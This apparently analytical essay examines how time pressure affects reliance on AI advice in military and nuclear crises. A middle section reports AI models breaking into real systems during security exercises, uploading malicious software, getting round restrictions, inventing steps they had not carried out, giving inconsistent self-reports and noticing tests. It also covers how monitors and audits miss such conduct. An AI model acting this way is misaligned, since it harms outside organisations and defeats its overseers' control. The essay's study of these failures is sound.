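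Bad data caused the error, and haste probably removed a chance to catch it. The best evidence for the role of haste is Cohen's report that commanders knew the intelligence was old and went ahead to save time. The shortage of time was partly induced, in Amoroso's sense. Commanders may have had good military reasons to hit mobile missile launchers within hours, but they could have waited a day for a new photograph of a building that had stood in the same place for years.

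Speed also multiplies the effect of errors in the data, a point Lawfare makes about AI in targeting generally. Suppose one record in 200 is dangerously out of date and nobody checks. At 100 targets a day, planners will choose a wrong one every two days on average. At 1,000 a day, they will choose five every day. The software is just as accurate at the higher speed, but commanders have less time to learn from one mistake before they make the next.

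The Pentagon seems to have been slow to learn from this strike. Cohen's sources said that Central Command "locked down" its interviews with the service members involved, although the interviews might have helped commanders still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. By early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay was because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

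That investigation produced a first report in April. Crust News, a strongly partisan outlet, says Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since, so most of what is known about its findings comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to software or away from it.

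The Pentagon also has not announced any change in how it checks targets. In May and June, senators introduced several bills on military AI, most of which would require some form of human control. Just Security points out that the bills do not specify how much time and information a person needs for that control to work. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough.

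### Generative systems in a nuclear crisis

Maven helped planners find and sort targets. Generative systems, such as those built on large language models, can also write assessments of an adversary's intentions and simulate what it might do next. Some scholars of nuclear strategy have recently argued that using them this way would make crises more dangerous in three ways.

Vivid simulations of nuclear escalation might make an unlikely outcome seem normal, so that planners start to prepare for it and perhaps consider pre-empting it. A system might also turn ambiguous evidence into a confident statement about an adversary's intentions. Troops moving towards a border may be preparing an attack or carrying out an exercise, and a ranking that puts "attack" first could hide how little anyone knows. Predictions might also be self-fulfilling. One side's system forecasts an attack, so that side puts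 its forces on alert. The other side's system treats the alert as a sign of hostile intent and recommends its own alert, which seems to confirm the original forecast.

A spiral of this kind is the most worrying case, because each government would be responding to something real. It resembles July 1914, when the Tsar's handwritten "and Baltic" contributed to the Kaiser's fears about his fleet. With automated analysis on both sides, a spiral that took days in 1914 might take an hour, which might leave nobody time to send the message that would stop it.

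These are arguments about what could happen, and their supporters illustrate them with fictional scenarios because no nuclear crisis has yet depended on such a system. People have also done all three without computers. Generals have long rehearsed unlikely wars and misread exercises. Showing that generative AI makes matters worse would require comparing it with the human analysts it assists or replaces, who get tired and have biases of their own.

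Supporters of automated analysis argue that its speed gives leaders more time. A system that recognises a routine exercise in two minutes instead of ten could prevent an alert. Analytic tools reportedly did something like this in a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, by clarifying what was happening at Pakistani bases. Some scholars add that a program could help a leader see a confrontation as the adversary sees it, or suggest a way to back down that nobody in the room had thought of.

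Whether that happens depends partly on how much material the system produces. If the president in the invented example has 13 minutes and the system gives her six scenarios that take two minutes each to read, she has one minute left to choose. A single overlooked option that took two minutes to read would leave her 11 minutes, but she would know less about how that option might fail.

A leader may want to know why an AI system recommends what it does. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders put off decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. That was probably sensible, and Amoroso and colleagues expect this kind of delay. Leaders have time for it in a crisis that lasts days, but Shanahan warns that in a launch-on-warning decision there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He thinks the risk extends well beyond nuclear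 command systems, because a leader may not know that software in an intelligence office or a conventional command wrote part of the assessment she is reading.

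## How time pressure changes reliance on AI advice

In most experiments, people relied more on AI advice under time pressure, but the effects were modest and some studies found the opposite. A president with one minute to decide, for example, would have time only to glance at an AI system's assessment, so she might rely on it more than she would with an hour.

Reliance is how far a person lets advice shape a decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which someone follows a machine's output, or fails to look beyond it, when other evidence should have outweighed it. It includes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as may have happened before the Minab strike.

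Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counts the *Vincennes* crew's decision to shoot down an airliner as an example, although the crew may have misread their system's data without distrusting it.

Psychologists often measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

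weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an intelligence officer thinks an adversary has 40 tanks near the border, an AI system estimates 80, and the officer settles on 50. The weight of advice is the officer's shift divided by the gap between the first two estimates, which is 10 / 40, or 0.25. It would be 0 if the officer ignored the system and 1 if the officer adopted its figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average.

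### When more reliance is better

Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose the officer's own estimates are typically off by 20 tanks. The table shows the typical error of the final estimate, assuming the officer's errors are unrelated to the system's and neither's estimates tend to be too high or too low.

| Weight of advice | System typically misses by 10 | System typically misses by 40 |
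|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 32.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |

The officer should move most of the way towards the better system's advice. The officer should give even the worse system's advice a little weight, because its mistakes partly cancel the officer's own. That benefit disappears if the officer's judgment and the system's advice are based on the same faulty report and contain the same mistake.

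Time pressure can change how much weight an officer should give an AI system's advice. If the officer's and the system's estimates are both typically off by 20, the best weight for the advice is 0.5. If a deadline increases the officer's typical error to 30 and the system's stays at 20, the best weight rises to about 0.69. Greater reliance under time pressure is therefore not necessarily a mistake. It does harm if people rely on the advice more than its quality justifies, or if they get worse at telling good advice from bad.

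### The pathology experiment

Rosbach's team tested how time pressure changes reliance on AI advice in a task that pathologists do at work. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, looked at 20 tissue images and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

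The average weight of advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). At these averages, a pathologist who first estimated 40 per cent and then saw an AI estimate of 60 per cent would move to 49.6 per cent without the countdown and 50.8 per cent with it.

The advice also cut the average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. The benefit looks larger under time pressure, which would justify some extra reliance, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

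Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a variant of the usual formula that ignores the direction in which a person changed their estimate. If a pathologist estimated 40, saw the AI's estimate of 60 and then changed to 20, the usual formula gives −1, but the variant gives 0.33. Anyone who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers, and the variant counts some of this variation as reliance. Haste may well make answers more variable, and that extra variation could account for part of the rise in measured reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. In a separate regression, the AI's estimate also had more influence under the countdown (0.48 against 0.41), but noisier first estimates could have affected that result too.

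The researchers measured how often wrong advice misled people by using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 per cent, someone who had been on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, correct advice moved someone from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI reduced the average error, but it moved people to the wrong side of the threshold slightly more often than to the correct side.

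Time pressure did not make wrong advice mislead people more often, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. The mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases.

The pathologists followed the AI's advice selectively. Its estimate influenced them much more when it was more accurate than their own first estimate (0.74) than when it was less accurate (0.30). Some of that gap would probably appear even if they had ignored the AI, because a second look at an image can also make an estimate more accurate. More experienced participants relied on the advice less, which limits the harm from wrong advice but also the benefit from correct advice.

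### Money and the clock

Financial stakes, like deadlines, can put people under pressure. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, first reported that performance pressure improved the use of AI advice. They paid online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then showed them a program's verdict and let them change their answers. Some workers lost part of a bonus for every mistake. Those who lost 80 cents per mistake switched to correct advice more often than workers on fixed pay, and they did not switch to wrong advice significantly more often. But overall accuracy was 48 per cent in one group and 49 per cent in the other, about the same as guessing.

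The revised version of the paper, with 302 participants, does not support the original conclusion. Workers with money at stake spent 40 per cent longer on their first answers but did not use the advice any better overall. A 30-second limit had a clearer effect. Workers under the limit switched to correct advice less often, gave in to wrong advice more often and were slightly less accurate.

Haduong and Smith attribute this to heavier reliance on the AI, and one worker said of the timed reviews that he or she "just went with it". But heavier reliance can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have made workers switch to correct advice more often. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. They also had time to spare within the 30 seconds, so feeling hurried may have done more harm than the limit itself. Explanations written by a language model had helped unhurried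 workers use the advice well, but the time limit eliminated that benefit.

The experiment *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant effect of higher stakes on how well people used advice. If anything, people with more at stake accepted wrong advice more often. This gives little reason to expect high stakes to make people careful with AI.

### Whether the advice comes first

In the hotel-review experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they could compare the two. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this order matters. Participants played doctors to imaginary aliens and used rules to choose a medicine for each patient's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants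 saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, and others only after they had answered. Those under time pressure had a 60-second timer for each puzzle, which turned red when it ran out, but they could carry on.

In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, the timer made those who saw the advice first accept significantly more bad recommendations (p = 0.008). They also accepted more of them than people who had to answer first, a difference that was not significant without the timer. Their accuracy was still about the same, and they finished each puzzle sooner. Accepting some over-reliance to save time can be reasonable when the adviser is usually right and no single mistake matters much.

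An earlier experiment with 159 people found a smaller increase, with people following 56 per cent of bad recommendations under a timer and 51 per cent without one, which may have been chance (p = 0.13). Each person worked both with and without the timer, and people kept up their pace after it was removed. If the same happens in military headquarters, officers used to approving recommendations in seconds may continue to do so when they have an hour.

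Answering before seeing the AI's advice also has a drawback. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, notes that answering first can make people accept less advice, whether right or wrong.

The effect also depends on which part of the decision the deadline cuts short. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which time pressure increased or reduced reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure was added. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people relied on AI more when they had little time to look at a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. A president may therefore rely more on an AI's conclusion if an aide gives it to her at the start of a ten-minute meeting than if the aide waits until she has formed a view.

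### What checking costs

Suppose an analyst has 30 seconds to decide whether a satellite image shows a missile launcher. Working it out alone would take 60 seconds, but checking the features an AI has highlighted takes 20, so the analyst has time to catch a mistake. If checking takes 45 seconds instead, the analyst has to either accept the AI's answer or go with a hunch, and the deadline does not determine which.

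Studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. Rosbach's team cite a 2008 experiment in which people depended on it more under time pressure and a 2022 experiment in which they depended on it less. Reading advice takes time, and a person who is confident in a quick judgement may skip it.

Emergency medical staff have reason to skip AI advice when the tool slows them down. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians, who worried that AI would be unreliable, reduce their autonomy and get in the way of their work. They cite earlier research showing that emergency staff often disregard tools that are cumbersome or that they don't trust. The interviews covered what clinicians expected of AI, and clinicians may behave differently when treating a patient. Still, the interviews suggest that badly designed advice could lead to under-reliance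 when time is shortest.

In *Raising the Stakes*, people who took longer to decide accepted less AI advice, both right and wrong. The extra time may have helped them form their own view, but they chose how long to take, so they may have taken longer because they already doubted the advice.

According to *Offloading Score* (2026), there is robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. The paper uses this assumption to test a new measure of reliance on AI, which should be higher for people who have one hour to complete a coding task than for people who have four. This is a sensible test of the measure if the assumption is true, but the result isn't independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

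### Past experience and visible errors

People can become less careful with an AI system that has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Ten of Haduong and Smith's participants said they began to rely on the AI after its first few verdicts matched their own. Someone working to a deadline saves time with every check they skip, and if the system is accurate, they will rarely see any harm from skipping it.

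People can learn from errors to correct this only if they notice the errors and know what caused them. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who played a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and the other how many to use in attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and made up to seven decisions per game.

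The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players left their defence unchanged and delayed their attack instead. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser. But they inferred this from how people played, and a player might also delay an attack to keep aircraft in reserve.

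Players who judged the advisers by results may also have come to trust the worse versions more, because the advisers were poorly trained in the easy games and well trained in the medium and hard ones. Every player had the same 30 seconds, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure contributed to the misplaced corrections.

### Future officers

Few experiments have tested people who might use AI advice in war. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) first studied 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, who had 10 or 7 seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. Participants then saw a possibly incorrect recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

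People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, at about 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of those with the least background and 16 per cent of those with the most. People also switched more in the harder rounds. But these rounds hid features of the aircraft as well as allowing less time, and they always came last, so time pressure may not explain the increase.

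Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9 per cent. Cadets had been right 77 per cent of the time in practice, against 52 per cent for civilians, so they probably had more correct initial answers to abandon, which makes their lower rate of switching more impressive. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

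The cadets and civilians reportedly rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44 and 45 per cent. Those figures are probably a misleading measure of aversion to AI advice. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people who kept an answer the AI had agreed with.

The comparison suggests that military education may reduce automation bias, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians did. The analysis did not compare time limits, so we don't know whether the cadets would still show less automation bias under a tighter deadline.

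### From experiments to war

These experiments are most informative about an officer who approves many similar recommendations a day. Like the participants, that officer makes repeated choices with limited time to check each one, so the finding that people accept more bad advice when it comes first and a timer is running probably applies. The effect may differ in size, because the pathologists faced a countdown on each image, whereas their everyday time pressure usually comes from having too many cases, and the online workers stood to lose a few dollars at most.

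A head of government's situation is much less like these experiments, because she faces too few crises to learn an AI system's weaknesses by using it. Researchers knew the right answer to every puzzle and could count how often people followed wrong advice, but a forecast of an adversary's intentions may be impossible to verify even after the crisis. The advisers in most of these experiments also gave only a number, a label or a short recommendation, and a two-page assessment from an AI system takes longer to check.

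In a real crisis, errors can be hard to see, checking can be slow, and advice can arrive before a leader has formed a view, all of which should make over-reliance more likely than in these experiments. But a leader also has staff who can challenge the advice, and she may distrust a system she has never used. Nearly all of the experiments tested people working alone, so they don't show which influence would be stronger.

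## Deciding in a crisis whether to accept an AI system's help

In the reliance experiments, people decided whether to follow a single piece of advice. A leader in a crisis may face the larger decision of whether to give an AI system access to government networks and authority to act on them. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) similarly distinguish decision-support systems, which leave the choice to people, from automated self-defence, in which a government in effect delegates the start of a conflict to a machine.

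Suppose a country is in a confrontation with its neighbour, and hackers have shut down much of the country's power grid and are moving into its military networks. The president's specialists would need two weeks to drive them out. An AI company offers its newest model, which could probably do the job in a day but would need full control of the networks. The president has to answer by evening. She knows the model is capable, but not whether it would cause serious damage in pursuit of the task or whether it picked up goals in training that its makers never intended.

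If the same model only recommended shutting down one server, her staff could judge the recommendation on its merits. If it controlled the networks, it might take thousands of actions before anyone reviewed the first, and some might be irreversible. She would have to judge the system instead of its advice. A record of accurate advice helps less with that, because a capable system with bad aims might also give accurate advice most of the time.

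In practice, taking advice from an AI system can overlap with giving it access or authority. A system that only gives advice may still need to read secret files, and an officer who approves each recommendation after 20 seconds has already handed over much of the authority to decide.

### An argument in four steps

There is a plausible argument that the president's decision will depend mostly on what she thought of AI before the crisis began:

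1. She has only hours to decide.
2. Good evidence about an AI system's aims takes longer than that to gather.
3. Stress makes near gains, such as restored power, count for more than remote dangers.
4. Her initial lean therefore settles the matter, and she probably leans towards accepting.

If the evidence can't arrive in time, it matters a great deal whether the decision-maker is already inclined to accept or refuse the AI system's help, even if she is perfectly calm. The claim about stress is needed only to predict which way she is inclined.

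No experiment seems to have tested this exact choice. The reliance experiments come closest, but their systems had no power to act. Each step of the argument therefore has to be judged separately, using evidence from other research.

### Whether leaders have only hours

Some crises last for weeks, which would leave time for at least a day or two of testing. But help can lose its value before the crisis ends. The hackers have another day in the networks for each day the president spends deciding.

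A more serious objection is that governments often make the important choice about an AI system in peacetime, years before the crisis and under no acute stress. Erskine and Miller list three American agreements from late 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, partnered with Palantir and Amazon to offer its models to defence and intelligence agencies. Meta did the same through partners such as Scale AI, and OpenAI partnered with Anduril on air defence. By the first day of the air campaign against Iran in 2026, Claude was already running inside the Maven targeting system, so presumably no commander had to decide that morning whether to use it.

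A decision made in peacetime does not cover every choice that comes up in a crisis, though. Officials who approved a model for summarising reports may want to let it act once a crisis starts, or to replace it with a newer version. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that AI systems are prone to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on, and that operators are likely to use general-purpose systems for tasks nobody has tested them on. Officials in a hurry are therefore more likely to be deciding whether to give a familiar system a bigger role than whether to adopt a new one.

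### How long it takes to assess a system's aims

The best evidence, from AI companies' experience in 2026, suggests that a good assessment takes weeks or months, although some useful checks take a day or less.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model in April, describes a 24-hour check that Anthropic ran before letting staff use the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, such as replaying a week of real staff requests and testing whether the model would steal secret keys. They found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing aims of its own, and recommended going ahead. The check revealed some problems, such as the model's tendency to make up steps it had not carried out, but missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff later used the model under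 monitoring.

Anthropic gave several reasons for this. The short window encouraged the team to look for blatant failures, long tasks were hard to simulate, and many of the worst behaviours were rare. Later monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. At a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an attempt. Clearly dishonest acts occurred in fewer than two responses in a million, so testers would need at least 1.5 million responses for the same chance of seeing one.

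Explaining bad behaviour can also take longer than finding it. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. The company at first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning regularly included statements that the internet was a simulation.

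Six weeks later, Anthropic revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Researchers reran the model from different points in the episode and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system. The company concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

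The September assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, which happened in January but which nobody found until August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

Reading a system's own explanation of its actions is one of the fastest checks, but it was misleading in the case of Mythos 5. An automated monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the system's reasoning, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results.

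Testers can sometimes quickly find a reason to refuse a system. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. At that rate, ten runs would reveal the problem about 90 per cent of the time. Understanding the problem took longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out 80 days after the institute's report. Clearing a system is also slow, because a day of good behaviour is weak evidence that rare bad behaviour won't occur. The runs in which Claude broke into the four sets of systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a president who must answer by evening might not see even one such test finish.

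Waiting periods for new models are a less direct guide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) linked the shorter wait to investors and competition. A government under attack would feel more pressure than a company feels from either.

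These waits limit speed but do not require anyone to examine a model's aims. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's comparison of the wait to "a control rod" on the automation of AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and ridicules it as far too weak. The promise covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so it does not restrict other uses of the new model during the 14 days.

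Automated audits are much faster than any of this. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 fairly small models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent when it also had the best additional tool. That tool helped much less with models that had learned the behaviour from examples and then received the stronger training against confessing.

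The investigator was itself a small model, so a better one might catch more. But every model in the study had something hidden, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a sound model. A president given ten guesses would not know which, if any, to believe.

Assessors can also start work before a crisis. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Such access is new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, and they called their review "relatively lightweight".

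Peacetime evidence may be a poor guide to how an AI system will behave in a crisis. Anthropic thinks behaviour like that in the break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A government in a cyber conflict might give that instruction, and might want the usual safeguards switched off, as they were in the exercises.

More time might not bring certainty either. Safety cases are structured arguments from evidence about how risky a system is. OpenAI would like to have them for its training runs, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence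 how to align superintelligent AI. That is a harder problem than assessing one existing model, but Lifland's view suggests that even a president with months to decide would face some uncertainty.

### Whether stress favours accepting

The claim about near gains and remote dangers is the weakest step in the argument. Experiments provide little evidence that acute stress makes people value later outcomes much less. The dangers can also be immediate. Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious software during a single task, so a reckless system might wreck the president's networks the same night. If she neglects that possibility, it is more likely because the damage is uncertain and hard to picture, while the blackout is already happening. A tight deadline could also make her think fewer steps ahead.

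Theories of behaviour under threat give different predictions about whether a leader would accept an AI system's help. Janis and Mann's hypervigilant leader would hastily accept it because it seems to offer quick relief. Threat rigidity predicts that a government would probably turn down a system it had never used. If stressed people choose whatever takes the least thought, as Mulay's gambling experiment hinted, the decision may depend on practical arrangements, since switching on an installed system is easy, while bringing in a new one may require contracts and security clearances.

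Erskine and Miller give another reason to expect leaders to accept an AI system's help. Because chatbots use humanlike language, leaders may come to believe that these systems reason about right and wrong and can bear responsibility. This belief would tempt leaders to hand over decisions they would rather not be responsible for, much like the buck-passing in Janis and Mann's theory. The worry is reasonable, but Erskine and Miller don't test it with an experiment. They also say the danger is this temptation, not AI systems escaping human control. The break-ins disclosed later in 2026 make loss of control harder to dismiss, although Anthropic found that its models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

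### What an initial lean does when time is short

The drift-diffusion model can include an initial lean if the running total of evidence starts at some value x0 instead of at zero. A negative x0 is a lean towards the wrong answer, while v is still the rate of evidence and a the decision threshold. Then:

chance of the right answer = (1 − exp(−2v(a + x0))) / (1 − exp(−4va))

The table shows the results when v = 1.

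| Threshold (a) | Lean towards the wrong answer (x0 = −0.25) | No lean | Lean towards the right answer (x0 = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 | 79% | 88% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 73% | 90% |

Suppose the president leans towards accepting the model's help, but the model is untrustworthy, so she should refuse. With a threshold of 1, she refuses 79 per cent of the time. If the deadline makes her lower the threshold to 0.5, she refuses only 46 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

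A president who leans towards distrust risks the opposite mistake. If the model is trustworthy, her chance of accepting it also falls from 79 to 46 per cent, and if she refuses, the hackers stay in the networks for two weeks unnecessarily. Haste therefore makes a leader's initial lean matter more, whether it is towards trust or distrust, and doesn't in itself favour acceptance. Leaning the right way instead of the wrong way raises the chance of a correct decision by about 2 percentage points with a threshold of 2, and by 44 with a threshold of 0.5.

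The argument that the president's lean decides the outcome requires both haste and weak evidence. When the evidence is good, a president who leans towards accepting says yes to 90 per cent of trustworthy systems and only 54 per cent of untrustworthy ones, even with the lower threshold. If evidence arrives at a quarter of the rate (v = 0.25), she accepts 79 per cent of trustworthy systems and 70 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so she barely tells them apart.

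Evidence about an AI system's aims may be weak because the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Mythos Preview during its main behavioural tests and, in about 29 per cent of transcripts, found signs that it was considering whether it was in a test. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that test results are a weaker basis for policy if models can tell when they are being tested. If a system behaved well only in tests, more tests of the same kind would wrongly increase the president's confidence in it.

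A lean towards accepting can be justified. In this model, with v = 1, a lean of 0.25 is the right starting point for someone with good reason to think that 62 per cent of such systems are trustworthy. At a threshold of 0.5, she would be right 73 per cent of the time overall, the same as someone with no lean, and would decide sooner. But in about three-quarters of her mistakes, she would be accepting an untrustworthy system. If that is worse than refusing a trustworthy one, she should require more evidence to accept a system than to refuse one.

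Nobody has measured these quantities for a real leader, so the percentages are only illustrations. Researchers could test the model by asking officials how much they trust AI, then putting them through a simulated crisis in which the system offered is sometimes sound and sometimes not. The model predicts that a shorter deadline should widen the gap in acceptance rates between trusting and distrustful officials. If there were equal numbers of each, and of sound and unsound systems, the overall acceptance rate should stay the same.

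### When skipping a check makes sense

A president who accepts a system without checking it may be making a sensible choice. A check is worth its delay if:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the system is bad, d is the chance that the check detects this, L is the loss from accepting a bad system undetected, and c is the harm from the delay. If p is 0.1, d is 0.6 and L is 100, the check reduces the expected loss by 6. She should check if the harm from the delay is 2, perhaps because the specialists have contained the hackers for now, but not if it is 10 because hospitals are running out of fuel for their generators.

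The rule assumes that she would otherwise accept the system, but accepting it may be unwise. If a sound system's help is worth 20, accepting a system without checking it gains her an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. If the help is worth only 5, she loses an average of 5.5 and would do better to refuse.

Checks also reject some sound systems. If this check rejected a tenth of them, and their help was worth 20, the value of the check would fall from 6 to 4.2. That would still exceed a loss of 2 from the delay.

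When a thorough check takes too long, a cruder one may still be worthwhile. An audit that detected 35 per cent of bad systems, about the basic rate in AuditBench, would be worth 3.5 units. If it took an hour and the delay did 1 unit of harm, the president should still run it. A real system might be harder or easier to catch than the models in that study.

The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance that the system is bad, and the president's initial leaning affects her estimate. When the loss from delay is 10, the full check is worthwhile only if p is above about 17 per cent. Two advisers who put p at 5 and 20 per cent would therefore disagree about the check even if they agreed about everything else. Stress or a tight deadline could also lead the president to overestimate the loss from delay and skip a check she had time for.

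The loss L depends on how much power the system would have. If the system could only make recommendations that her staff reviewed, L might be 10 instead of 100. The check would then be worth 0.6, and even a delay that did 2 units of harm would be too long.

### What refusing costs

A president who refuses all AI help because she doubts a system's aims may deliberate worse without it. Probasco and colleagues describe an American intelligence research programme called REASON, meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. A tool like that might remind tired staff of an explanation they had dropped.

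She needs less confidence in a system's aims to consider its suggestions than to give it control of her networks, because her staff can judge the suggestions on their merits. She still needs some, since a system could mislead her staff by leaving something out, and people in a hurry may not notice.

The system's answers about its own trustworthiness should count for much less. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic's researchers questioned it about its break-in. It was more likely to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

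The advice a decision-maker would get without AI has faults too. According to Probasco and colleagues, few combat models other than those based on physics have been adequately validated, yet commanders receive results from the unvalidated ones. Human advisers also have careers and departments to protect. The useful comparison is between the AI system's advice and theirs, given the time the decision-maker has to check either.

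## Ways to protect deliberation before and during a crisis

A leader who has one evening to decide whether to rely on an AI system will do better if her government has prepared for that decision. Preparation can also reduce the effects of stress and give her more options and more time to choose. Each measure has drawbacks, and researchers have tested very few of these measures on people who run governments.

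### Training, rest and rotation

Stress-exposure training has three phases. Trainers first explain how people tend to react to the pressures of the job, so that trainees aren't surprised by a pounding heart. They then teach ways of coping, such as slowing one's breathing or deciding which tasks to drop first. Finally, trainees practise the job under gradually increasing stress. A warning officer might learn to check an alarm against a second sensor in a quiet room, then do it amid shouting, then with a time limit as well. Severe stress comes last because it can prevent people from learning the skill.

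In 1996 Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of stress inoculation training, the clinical method behind this approach, with 1,837 participants in total. Training correlated at 0.51 with lower performance anxiety, 0.37 with lower general anxiety and 0.30 with better performance under stress. If the trained and untrained groups were the same size, the last figure means that the average trained person did better than about 73 per cent of untrained people. That is a useful gain, but few of the tasks resembled policymaking. Training also reduced anxiety more than it improved performance, so officials who become calmer may perform only slightly better.

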